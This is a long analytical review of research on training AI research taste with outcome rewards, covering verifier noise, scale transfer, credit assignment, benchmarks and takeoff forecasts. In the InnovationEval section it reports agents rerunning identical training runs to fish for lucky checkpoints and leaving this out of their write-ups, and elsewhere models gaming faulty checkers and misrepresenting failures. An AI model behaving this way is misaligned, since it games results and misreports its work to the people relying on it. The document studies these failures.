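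Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are much less optimistic. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned mathematics nearly as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed those, models trained on wrong answers were 8% to 10% less accurate than models trained on right ones, and several algorithms designed to tolerate noise didn't help. They also corrected the 62% of 600 examples that contained mistakes in a sample from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

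The difference between these results probably comes from the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors every time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out. In Zhu and Kang's data, a problem with a wrong answer kept that same answer throughout training. Stored experiment results are more like Zhu and Kang's data. If an idea got lucky in its only run, training rewards that lucky result on every pass over the data, so a laboratory would do better to add new pairs than to train repeatedly on old ones.

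Errors that follow a pattern can be worse than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker built to make specific mistakes. Random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting bad answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off lower than it did with an error-free checker. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like code with a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

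The checker's initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few bad answers at first, because training made those answers more common.

### Whether small results hold at large scale

Small experiments can be systematically misleading. If an idea helps small models but not large ones, repeating the small experiment will produce the same misleading result every time.

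In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as larger ones. They trained small models on each of 23 datasets and compared the ranking with that of larger models of up to a billion parameters. They tuned the larger models separately for each dataset, as a laboratory would. When the small models used the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the rank correlation was below 0.75. If the scores follow bell curves, the small models put at most about 78% of dataset pairs in the same order as the larger models.

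A much lower learning rate raised the correlation between small-model and large-model rankings of datasets above 0.92, which means about 88% of pairs were in the same order. With tiny steps, a model's progress depends mostly on how closely the training text matches the test text, and this match is similar for small and large models. Larger steps add effects that depend on the training settings, and a slight change in learning rate was enough to reverse which of two datasets looked better. A biased experiment can therefore sometimes be fixed, but only if someone notices the bias.

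Changes to the model itself may transfer better, provided researchers tune the small models carefully. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. The predictions were accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but they found no usable trend with only 4 or 16. Fewer settings work well in small models. About 8% came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A good idea can therefore look bad in a small experiment because the researcher chose poor settings.

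They then tried their method on the question of where in a transformer to put the layers that rescale its internal signals. The field had taken nearly three years to settle it. About 1,500 small runs, which together used as much compute as a handful of runs at a billion parameters, favoured the placement that researchers now use.

Even so, the answer depended on how Lourie and colleagues fitted the curves. One fit predicted that the rejected placement would eventually win at scales beyond those tested, while another predicted that it wouldn't. The researchers decided partly on other evidence, including how hard each version was to tune, and wrote, "The small scale is informative, but requires judgment." Turning small results into a label about large models thus takes some of the experimental taste that training on the label is supposed to teach.

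The errors can go in either direction. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting a model's weights closer to zero lowered its loss by about 0.05 at 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Two other parts of the design had caused the gain to shrink, and changing them restored it. A reward based on the larger run alone would have penalised a good idea for problems elsewhere in the design.

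In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), the compute saved by an architecture called Untied-Grow increased with scale, so small experiments would undervalue an idea like this. The paper's fitted scaling law implies that a thousandfold increase in compute would make Untied-Grow's compute multiplier over the standard design about 40% larger.

Training for longer can also reverse a ranking. *Auto-Research Arena* took six programs that AI agents had found using ten-minute training runs and ran each for an hour. Some stayed ahead of the starting program for more than 40 minutes, but the starting program had overtaken all six by the end. In at least two, the learning rate had fallen to zero or nearly zero before the half-hour mark, so their models learned less and less from the extra time. A model rewarded on ten-minute runs would learn to propose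 learning-rate schedules like these.

None of these experiments used models larger than about 1.5 billion parameters, so they can't show how well the results carry over to the largest models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small experiments alone can never settle this, because someone has to check the predictions at a larger scale.

Larger checks are expensive because compute grows with the square of model size when training data grows in proportion to it. A run at a billion parameters costs as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million. Starting from the $100 run, the price of a label rises as follows.

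| Model size | One run of each idea | 22 runs of each idea | Expert hours for the price of one run of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model | $200 | $4,400 | 1.7 |
| 10 times larger | $20,000 | $440,000 | 170 |
| 100 times larger | $2 million | $44 million | 17,000 |
| 1,000 times larger | $200 million | $4.4 billion | 1.7 million |

For small models, running an experiment costs about as much as getting an expert's opinion. For models a hundred times larger, the money spent on a single comparison would pay for more than eight years of an expert's working time, which helps explain why laboratories leave such decisions to senior researchers.

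A laboratory doesn't need many labels at the largest model sizes, though. If small experiments rank 80% of pairs correctly, they can supply most of the training signal. But if a recognisable kind of idea helps only small models, training on these results would make such ideas more common. Larger runs could expose these errors, much as fresh experiments did for Lin and colleagues, provided the laboratory tests the ideas its model has started to favour.

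### Credit assignment over long projects

Testing many decisions together is less of a problem when a laboratory controls how it combines them. A balanced design can test 50 changes in 52 small runs. Each change is on in 26 runs and off in the other 26, and every other change is on equally often in both halves. If the effects add up, every change gets a comparison of 26 runs against 26. For a gain of half a standard deviation, each comparison is right about 96% of the time. The 52 runs cost $5,200 in total, or $104 per change, compared with $4,400 for testing a single pair separately.

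In practice, effects often aren't additive. For instance, the gain from small initial weights depended on other parts of the design. The method also fails for a sequence of decisions, because a researcher chooses the second experiment after seeing the result of the first.

Suppose a project fails after 20 such decisions, of which only the first was bad. The basic form of GRPO gives every step the same score, so it would discourage all 20. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on AI agents that carry out long tasks, notes that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

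The classic remedy is a learned estimate of future success. Let $V(s_t)$ be the estimated chance that the project succeeds, given everything that has happened up to step *t*. The credit for the decision at that step is

$$\text{credit}_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a project has an estimated 40% chance of success. The model commits to an approach that experienced researchers know to be a dead end, and the estimate falls to 15%. Later it notices the problem and switches approaches, and the estimate rises to 35%. The first decision gets −0.25 and the second +0.20, even if the project then fails for another reason. All the credits add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, so the method divides the original reward among the decisions without adding a new one.

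*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of 69 papers up to July 2026 on credit assignment for language models, covers several ways to obtain this estimate. In one, a developer returns to a decision, lets the model continue from there several times and counts how often it succeeds. This is cheap for a mathematics problem. In a small research project where each continuation costs $100, running eight from each of two options would cost $1,600 for a single decision. The method would be unaffordable for a project that takes months.

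In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model reviews a finished attempt and uses what happened to estimate how much each step was worth. Faraday's judge made similar estimates. This takes less compute than comparing several attempts because it needs only one, but it depends on how well the reviewer can predict what would have happened if a step had been different.

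Developers can also reward intermediate steps, such as reproducing a known result or improving a small model. These rewards arrive sooner, but a person has to choose the milestones, and the model may learn to reach them without advancing the project. Small pilot runs, like those that Foster and colleagues gave their agent, also help update the estimate of success before the project has used most of its compute. So does a scaling law, which uses the results of several small runs to predict the result of a large one.

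All these remedies shorten the wait, but they need finished projects to learn from or check against. A laboratory could complete thousands of projects that each take a few days on one chip, so it could train good estimates for them, but it has no comparable record of projects that ended in a large training run.

### Whether a noisy reward is enough to anchor a model's own judgment

People acquire scientific judgment from feedback that is rare, late and often wrong, so perhaps a model could too. A more optimistic argument about outcome rewards is that a model implicitly evaluates actions whenever it chooses between them, so rewarding a successful attempt strengthens the evaluations behind it as well as the actions. The model could then apply its improved judgment to half-finished work that no external reward has scored. If so, the external reward doesn't have to be exact, because it only has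 to anchor the model's own evaluations.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, is encouraging evidence that delayed rewards can work. A simple rule scored its final answers but not the reasoning that led to them. During training, its responses grew from a few hundred words to many thousands, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose as they did. Many people had expected a single reward at the end of such long reasoning to be too weak to teach much.

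The work on random noise also supports the argument. If a reward is right more often than chance, its errors tend to cancel out and the model's judgment still improves. But an anchor has to correct the model when its own judgment is wrong, and Zhu and Kang's experiment shows how this can fail. They trained a model on wrong answer keys that it had generated itself, so the reward often favored mistakes the model was already inclined to make, and training strengthened them. The model earned 149% more reward on average than with correct keys but learned less mathematics.

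This could easily happen with research taste. A model trained on the field's papers probably shares the field's preferences. If its reward comes from citations, or from benchmarks that favour the same kinds of work, the reward will reinforce those preferences. Experimental results are a better reward because they can show that both the model and the field are wrong, though small experiments may all be biased towards ideas that work only on small models.

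In a mathematical model of training by Rad and colleagues, good answers become more common only if the AI model already produces some, and it eventually settles on whichever good approach was most common at the start. This suggests that, in research, a noisy reward could sharpen a model's existing judgment but would do little to encourage an unusual approach. Zou and colleagues try to counter this tendency by including penalties for sameness in their reward.

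*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) trains a model's behaviour together with the internal evaluator that rewards it, on the premise that a reward for the outcome alone is too coarse for long tasks. The experiments on noise don't test that premise, because they used mathematics, database queries and short programs, which a computer can score almost at once. They show that models can tolerate many random errors in the reward, but not that they can learn from a few results that arrive months later.

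The argument about an internal evaluator also requires that a model choose its own problems if it is to learn problem selection, because training improves only the judgments the model has made itself. A laboratory could allow that for a thousand small projects, at a cost of about $100,000 in compute. The projects could all be compared on one scale by their effect on later models, but the laboratory gets only a few results a year for that reward.

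## Whether taste learned on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended research

Outcome rewards require a defined score, and much of research doesn't have one. A researcher has to choose the problem and often the measure of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, add that researchers must decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when an approach has failed and they need to start over.

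A model trained on thousands of scored problems might also make good decisions in open-ended research. If it has learned to run quick, informative tests first, that habit should help even when the work isn't scored. But it may also have learned to try many small changes and keep whatever raises the score, which doesn't help it decide whether the score is worth raising.

### The apple-picking model

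Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower apples. People are slower but can reach them all. If a share λ of the apples is within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on agents shrinks only the first term.

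Suppose agents can find 60% of the improvements, and find those five times as fast as people do for the same money. One unit of spending is the amount people alone would need to find 63% of all the improvements.

| Units spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found by the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 39% | 57% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% | 74% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 90% |

The agents are ahead of people at first, then stall. Doubling their budget from one unit to two gains almost nothing, which is why Cunningham and Shetty say that two agents aren't as good as two humans even when one agent is as good as one human. The best plan in this example is to spend the first 0.36 units on agents and the rest on people. A stronger model raises λ, so agents can pick more apples until they run out at the new height.

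Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied optimization problem before they stopped making progress. Their best evidence is the public contest to speed up nanoGPT training, which keeps a record of every improvement. The training algorithm Muon, a human contribution, cut training time by 21%, and the developers of several very large models have since adopted it. Among the AI contributions, one replaced slow loops with library calls and another merged two GPU operations, and each cut training time by about 1%.

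When agents do AI research, the improvements they find also make the next generation of agents more capable. Suppose each additional 1% of the possible improvements lets the next generation find improvements two steps harder, and each step contains another 0.6% of the total. Every 1% then leads to another 1.2%, and progress continues without people. If each step contains only 0.4%, every 1% leads to 0.8%, and progress dies out. The outcome depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain just beyond the agents' current ability.

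The model has a weakness as a forecast because it defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick. If an agent found the next Muon, that apple would count as low. The model also assumes that finding one apple doesn't help anyone find the next. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search, and aren't sure how much this would change the results. It could change them a lot for research taste, because much of taste is knowing where to look.

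### What the model predicts for trained taste

Cunningham and Shetty don't discuss training a model in taste, but their equation suggests two effects to look for. Training on scored problems could raise $r_A$, so that the agent finds the same improvements sooner, or raise λ. In the example, doubling $r_A$ halves the cost of finding the easy 60% and leaves the ceiling unchanged.

There is some reason to expect that training will mostly make an agent faster at solving problems it can already solve. If every attempt at a harder problem fails, reinforcement learning has no success to strengthen. Consistent with this, the model that Si and colleagues trained on measured results proposed the same two simple changes more and more often. However, an agent does sometimes solve problems at the very edge of its ability, and training on those successes could extend that ability a little each time.

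A model can think of a good idea and still not try it. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes two models that tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. They improved on their starting program by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both also considered using smaller images early in training, the idea that let Anthropic's Fable set a new record, but neither tried it. This was a failure of taste, even though the problem had a clear score.

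Open-ended research also requires choosing the problem, which the apple-picking model represents as choosing a tree. An agent that practises on problems chosen by somebody else gets no feedback on that choice. The model therefore gives no reason to expect practice on scored problems to improve problem selection, though it doesn't rule it out.

### A score to raise, but a method to invent

Owen and Bye's test, InnovationEval, lies somewhere between tuning and open-ended research, because the agents had a metric to improve but had to invent a method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

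Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed down training, and it seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. (According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what such a model could do.)

When the agents got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to produce a good result. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

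GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before the study was finished, and their training data probably included descriptions of SDPO, but neither matched the original result. Astra did best, by building on an unacknowledged partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO, but misinterpreted several bad results and abandoned it. A model that recalls a good method therefore still needs experimental taste.

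One invention is a very small sample, and SDPO is a demanding standard because Owen and Bye chose it knowing that it had worked. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to invent something as good. Still, the result is very different from that on TasteVal, where leading models match or beat experts on tasks in which neither the models nor the experts invented anything. Transfer may therefore be limited even on tasks that still have a score.

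### Research with no score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions that came with no score to optimize. They obtained the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables has changed in character. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

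The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, though nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents' problems began when they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets. They treated weak results as refutations and moved on to less ambitious ideas. On the personas task, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the tables task, it discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, committed to arguing that no such detector could exist. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap".

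A person had chosen both questions, so the agents failed at judging how much evidence was enough, not at selecting problems. A scored task supplies part of that judgment, because an agent can see that its score hasn't improved and that it has time left to try something else.

In place of a score, the agents had feedback from a separate copy of the model. It reviewed their drafts through fifteen rounds of revision, never accepted a draft, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

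Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that could reliably judge research would allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But they note that both papers reviewed deserved rejection, so the results can't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. Even a good reviewer would have to remain accurate when a model is trained to maximise its scores, and many language model judges have failed to do so.

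A repeat of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. Sol used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. But it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly, whereas in InnovationEval the same model repeated runs to get a lucky result. The difference could have many causes, since there was only one run of each kind, but a target number may itself encourage worse science.

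Two questions can't establish much about research in general. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Newer models might do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant abilities as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

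Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff grade the output against the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

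Astra could carry out an experiment without understanding it. In a pilot study, it set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

By November the gap between the leaders had widened. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If ability on scored tasks simply carried over to unscored work, the two models should do about equally well on it, so something else in how the companies train them must matter.

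On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for letting a model supply its own reward.

A newer benchmark, Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, also requires agents to choose the measure of success. In each of its 25 machine learning challenges, an agent has 12 hours to develop its own experiments and evaluation metrics. All five models tested fell below the target.

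These studies show that models with excellent results on scored problems can be poor at unscored research, which limits how much can have carried over so far. But none of the studies compares a model before and after training on scored problems, so they can't show how much worse the models would be without that training.

### Worse taste or different taste

Most of the evidence from work without an automatic score relies on human judgment. If an AI had better taste than its graders, but its taste was unfamiliar to them, they might give its best ideas low marks.

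This objection applies most to *IdeaTaste*, because its main measure is agreement with what people went on to do. Its six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, and a language model compared them with the papers that followed in 2026 on problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The equivalent figure for citing the same earlier work was 26%.

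Models that agree more with the field don't necessarily write better proposals. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, an older one from Meta, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

Those reviewers were there to check whether the unusual proposals were better than they looked. Eleven of them assessed 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers, without knowing which was which.

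| Rating out of 100 | Human papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 63 | 58 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 |
| Overall | 49 | 39 |

Proposals with a human counterpart trailed the papers by 15 points on expected success, and those without one trailed by 26. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

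That may well be right, but the review doesn't settle it. Both groups of proposals trailed the human papers by the same 11 points in overall rating. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the human papers, so any prejudice against AI could have affected the scores. The human papers had also already been filtered, since ideas that fail completely rarely become papers. Expected success is also a forecast, and when Wen and colleagues asked experts to predict which of two ideas had worked better, the experts' majority vote did no better than chance.

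*IdeaTaste* also reports a result that depends less on anyone's opinion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1,136 proposals on automated research, the same as the number of human papers in that area. The human papers covered 200 tasks. The model covered 36 when it chose its own topics, and 192 when the researchers assigned topics and let later agents read earlier proposals. Even if all 36 tasks were good choices, a laboratory would gain little from a thirtieth proposal on the same task.

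This also complicates the paper's conclusion that models have more trouble choosing an approach than a topic. The model came closest to covering the field's tasks when people supplied the topics.

The objection doesn't apply to InnovationEval, because a method that trained models better would have scored well however strange it looked. It also doesn't apply to the speedrun contests, or to TasteVal's version with a withheld metric, where a hidden numerical score decided the result. Some of the errors in unscored work are also clear without such a score. Mistaking one's own bad setting for a discovery is an error in any research style, as is concluding from six failures that success is impossible.

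But every result that fully avoids the objection comes from a task with a score, so a person had already decided what counted as success. Problem selection is therefore the part of taste with the weakest evidence on either side. Testing it without human judgment would require measuring the consequences of choosing a problem.

### An outcome reward for choosing problems

A good choice of problem often makes later work easier. Muon was worth more than the 21% it saved in one contest, because other people could use it elsewhere. *IdeaTaste* mentions earlier work that scored single ideas by their later impact. Citations record this sort of influence, but they depend on what other researchers choose to notice.

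A laboratory could measure the effect more directly. Suppose a project costs *c* GPU-hours, and later projects *j* each need a certain amount of compute to reach their goals. The reward for having chosen the project could be

$$R = \sum_j \left(c_j^{\text{without}} - c_j^{\text{with}}\right) - c$$

where the two terms in brackets are the compute that project *j* needs without and with the earlier result. If the project costs 500 GPU-hours and ten later projects each save 80, the reward is 300.

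Nobody can observe the "without" term for human researchers, because they can't forget a result and redo the work. But an AI agent can start again from a copy that has never seen the result. Rerunning ten small projects of 40 GPU-hours each would cost about $1,000 in compute at Jaffe and Sherburn's prices. Such a reward looks feasible for small projects, though no published experiment appears to have used one.

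Rewarding a result for how much it helps later projects would have the usual problems of delay and noise, and some others. If the same model chose the later projects, it could pick ones that happened to need its earlier result, which would raise the reward without any useful progress. A good invention could also receive too little reward because the agents given it can't use it. Owen and Bye's agents, for example, fell short of SDPO even when they had the paper. And if another project would have produced the same result a week later, most of the credit is undeserved.

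The formula also doesn't measure whether the later projects are worth doing. A discovery that makes ten pointless projects easier gets the same reward as one that helps with ten important ones. The laboratory could value those projects by what they make possible, but that chain has to end in something that somebody wants for its own sake.

### Skill and values

Much of problem selection is still a matter of skill. Suppose a laboratory wants to halve the cost of training a model, and its researchers disagree about whether work on the data or the architecture is more likely to achieve that. Experiments can show who is right, and an AI model could in principle learn to make that choice better than any of them.

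Now suppose researchers are deciding whether to spend the year making training cheaper or making models more honest. Better forecasts would help, since one of the projects might be hopeless. But two people could agree on every forecast and still choose differently because they care about different things. The discussions Baig and colleagues recorded contained about as many disagreements over forecasts as over what matters.

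An outcome reward can teach a model only to predict which research will succeed. The reward needs a goal before it can score anything, and no experimental result can show that the goal was the right one. A model trained on human verdicts would learn some mixture of this predictive skill and its raters' preferences about goals, and its developer might not be able to tell the two apart.

Choosing a measure of success also involves both values and skill. To build a test of honesty, somebody has to decide whether a technically true but misleading answer counts as honest, which is a question of values. They also have to foresee how a model could pass the test without being honest, which takes skill. Wen and colleagues failed to predict any of the ways their agents would exploit the scoring.

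A developer can reduce the part that depends on values by stating one broad goal and letting the AI choose every problem to work on in pursuit of it. Stating a goal takes much less human time than rating thousands of proposals. The developer would probably want to keep choosing the goal even if an AI had excellent taste, just as a patient who trusts a surgeon's skill still wants to decide whether to have the operation.

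## What a lasting need for human judgment would do to takeoff forecasts

A laboratory where people only set the goals and AI did everything else could still have a fast takeoff, because setting a goal takes very little time. Human judgment would slow progress much more if AI systems continually needed it to improve their taste, or if people still had to do part of the research. Forecasters' equations give a rough idea of the size of both effects.

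### How the AI Futures Model works

In the AI Futures Model, research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput:

$$\text{research effort} = T \times X$$

Throughput *X* is how much experimenting a laboratory can do with its coding labour and experiment compute. Taste *T* is how much the laboratory gets out of each experiment, with the median researcher at 1 and the best in a thousand at about 4. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of notes for a separate takeoff simulation, models taste more simply, with a team of taste *T* drawing *T* experiments at random from a pool and running the best one.

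Research effort raises software efficiency *S*, which doubles when a laboratory can train an equally good model with half the compute:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-b} \times T \times X$$

The exponent *b* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *b* is 0, every doubling of *S* takes the same amount of research effort. If *b* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last.

Better software also produces AI with better taste. If the laboratory's chips stay the same, taste rises in proportion to $S^m$. With constant throughput, the growth rate of software efficiency is then

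$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{m-b}$$

Progress accelerates when *m* is greater than *b*, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the condition for a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of *S* takes $2^{b-m}$ times as long as the one before. If *b* is 1, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last when *m* is 1.2, and about 15% more when *m* is 0.8.

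When the model came out, Lifland's median settings were about 0.25 for *m* and about 0.32 for *b*, so the condition failed. The AI Futures Project counts doublings of research speed instead of software efficiency, and with these settings each doubling of research speed would have taken about 20% longer than the last. But he was very unsure of both numbers, and the condition held in 38% of his simulations.

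A takeoff can still happen without a taste-only singularity, because laboratories keep adding chips and AI keeps getting better at coding. In Lifland's median simulation, superintelligence arrived about five years after AI fully automated coding.

### Three ways for taste to grow

The formula can show what human judgment would change, though the numbers here are illustrations and not forecasts. Suppose a laboratory's AI starts with the taste of a median researcher, and throughput and chips stay fixed. Let *b* be 1 and *m* be 1.2, and let the first doubling of software efficiency take six months if taste improves freely. The laboratory could be in one of three situations:

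- Taste improves with the models. Some reward, such as experiment results, keeps working however good the AI becomes.
- Taste stops at the level of its human raters. It improves just as fast until it reaches four times the starting level, about that of the best researchers, and then stays there.
- Taste grows only as fast as people can label. It doubles once a year, whatever else the models learn to do.

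| Doubling of software efficiency | Taste improves with the models | Taste stops at the raters' level | Taste grows with labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 7.4 months |
| Second | 5.2 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Third | 4.5 | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 37.1 | 11.5 |
| All five | 23 months | 76 months | 50 months |

If AI research taste were limited to the raters' level, the limit would be hard to detect early. After two doublings, the laboratory with limited taste is only about a week behind the one whose taste improves freely. But the fifth doubling takes the limited laboratory three years, compared with three and a half months for the other.

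Once taste stops improving, each doubling takes $2^b$ times as long as the last. In the example, *b* is 1, so the sixth doubling after the limit takes 32 times as long as the first. With Lifland's value of 0.32, each doubling would take only about 25% longer than the last, and the sixth would take three times as long as the first. Forecasters don't know which value is closer to the truth.

The limit on a model's taste could also be higher than the best individual researcher's taste, since a model can learn from many people's combined judgments. But a higher limit would only delay the slowdown. If taste could reach 40 times its starting level instead of four, software efficiency would double nearly three more times before the slowdown began.

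When taste depends on labelling, software efficiency settles at one doubling a year, however good the models get, because taste doubles once a year. Even this pace may be hard to keep up. If doubling taste requires doubling the total number of labels, the laboratory has to double its labelling staff every year. That is possible for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But a team of 100 experts that doubled every year would exceed 100,000 after ten years. If the laboratory kept the same 100 experts, each doubling of software efficiency would eventually take about 41% longer than the one before.

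A mixture may be more realistic than any of these. Suppose experimental taste contributes 0.8 to *m* and problem selection contributes 0.4. While both improve, *m* is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If problem selection then stops improving at its raters' level, *m* falls to 0.8 and progress slows, even though the AI is still getting better at designing and interpreting experiments. The AI Futures Model can't show this directly because it has a single number for taste, and AI simply replaces the researchers it surpasses.

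### What the forecasters allow for

The AI Futures Model also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland expects full coding automation later than the model predicts, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He guesses that data would delay automation "a bit", at least where synthetic data can't fully replace real data. The same two concerns were the main reasons he moved his median later by about a year and a half when the model first came out.

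This adjustment covers the period before AI automates coding. A shortage of feedback on research taste would matter most after that, when Lifland expects faster progress than the model predicts, mainly because AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Halstead is more cautious about the fastest takeoffs. He gives a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks, in which one step has to wait for another, would make the takeoff last at least six months. Waiting for people to review research could be such a bottleneck, though he doesn't mention it.

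The strongest evidence for a faster takeoff comes from the TasteVal benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn started with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the AI Futures Model, in which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They replaced that rate with the one they had measured, a doubling every 4.6 points, and ran the model 10,000 times.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal rate |
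|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because they depend on three assumptions about taste:

1. The rate since December 2025 continues for the whole forecast.
2. Taste improves as fast in a laboratory's large-scale research as on tasks that need only one GPU.
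3. The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as problem selection, improve at the same rate as the parts it does.

Less than a year of data is weak evidence that the trend will continue. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier rose only about half as fast as in Kokotajlo's settings.

The forecasts depend most on the assumption about problem selection. Suppose experimental taste and problem selection count equally, so that overall taste is the square root of their product. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points and problem selection doesn't improve at all, overall taste doubles only every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo had assumed, so using it in the model would lower the probability of a taste-only singularity below 51%. The TasteVal result would raise that probability only if problem selection doubled at least once every 31 points or so. Nobody has measured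 whether it does, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their forecasts are upper bounds if the unmeasured parts of taste improve more slowly.

### When people still do part of the research

People might also remain part of the research process itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They follow a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the links is greater than one:

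$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The ratio $g_A/g_R$ compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, which matches a *b* of 1 in the AI Futures Model. The last term is about 6.5, because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 6.5 points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must add more than about 15% to research effort.

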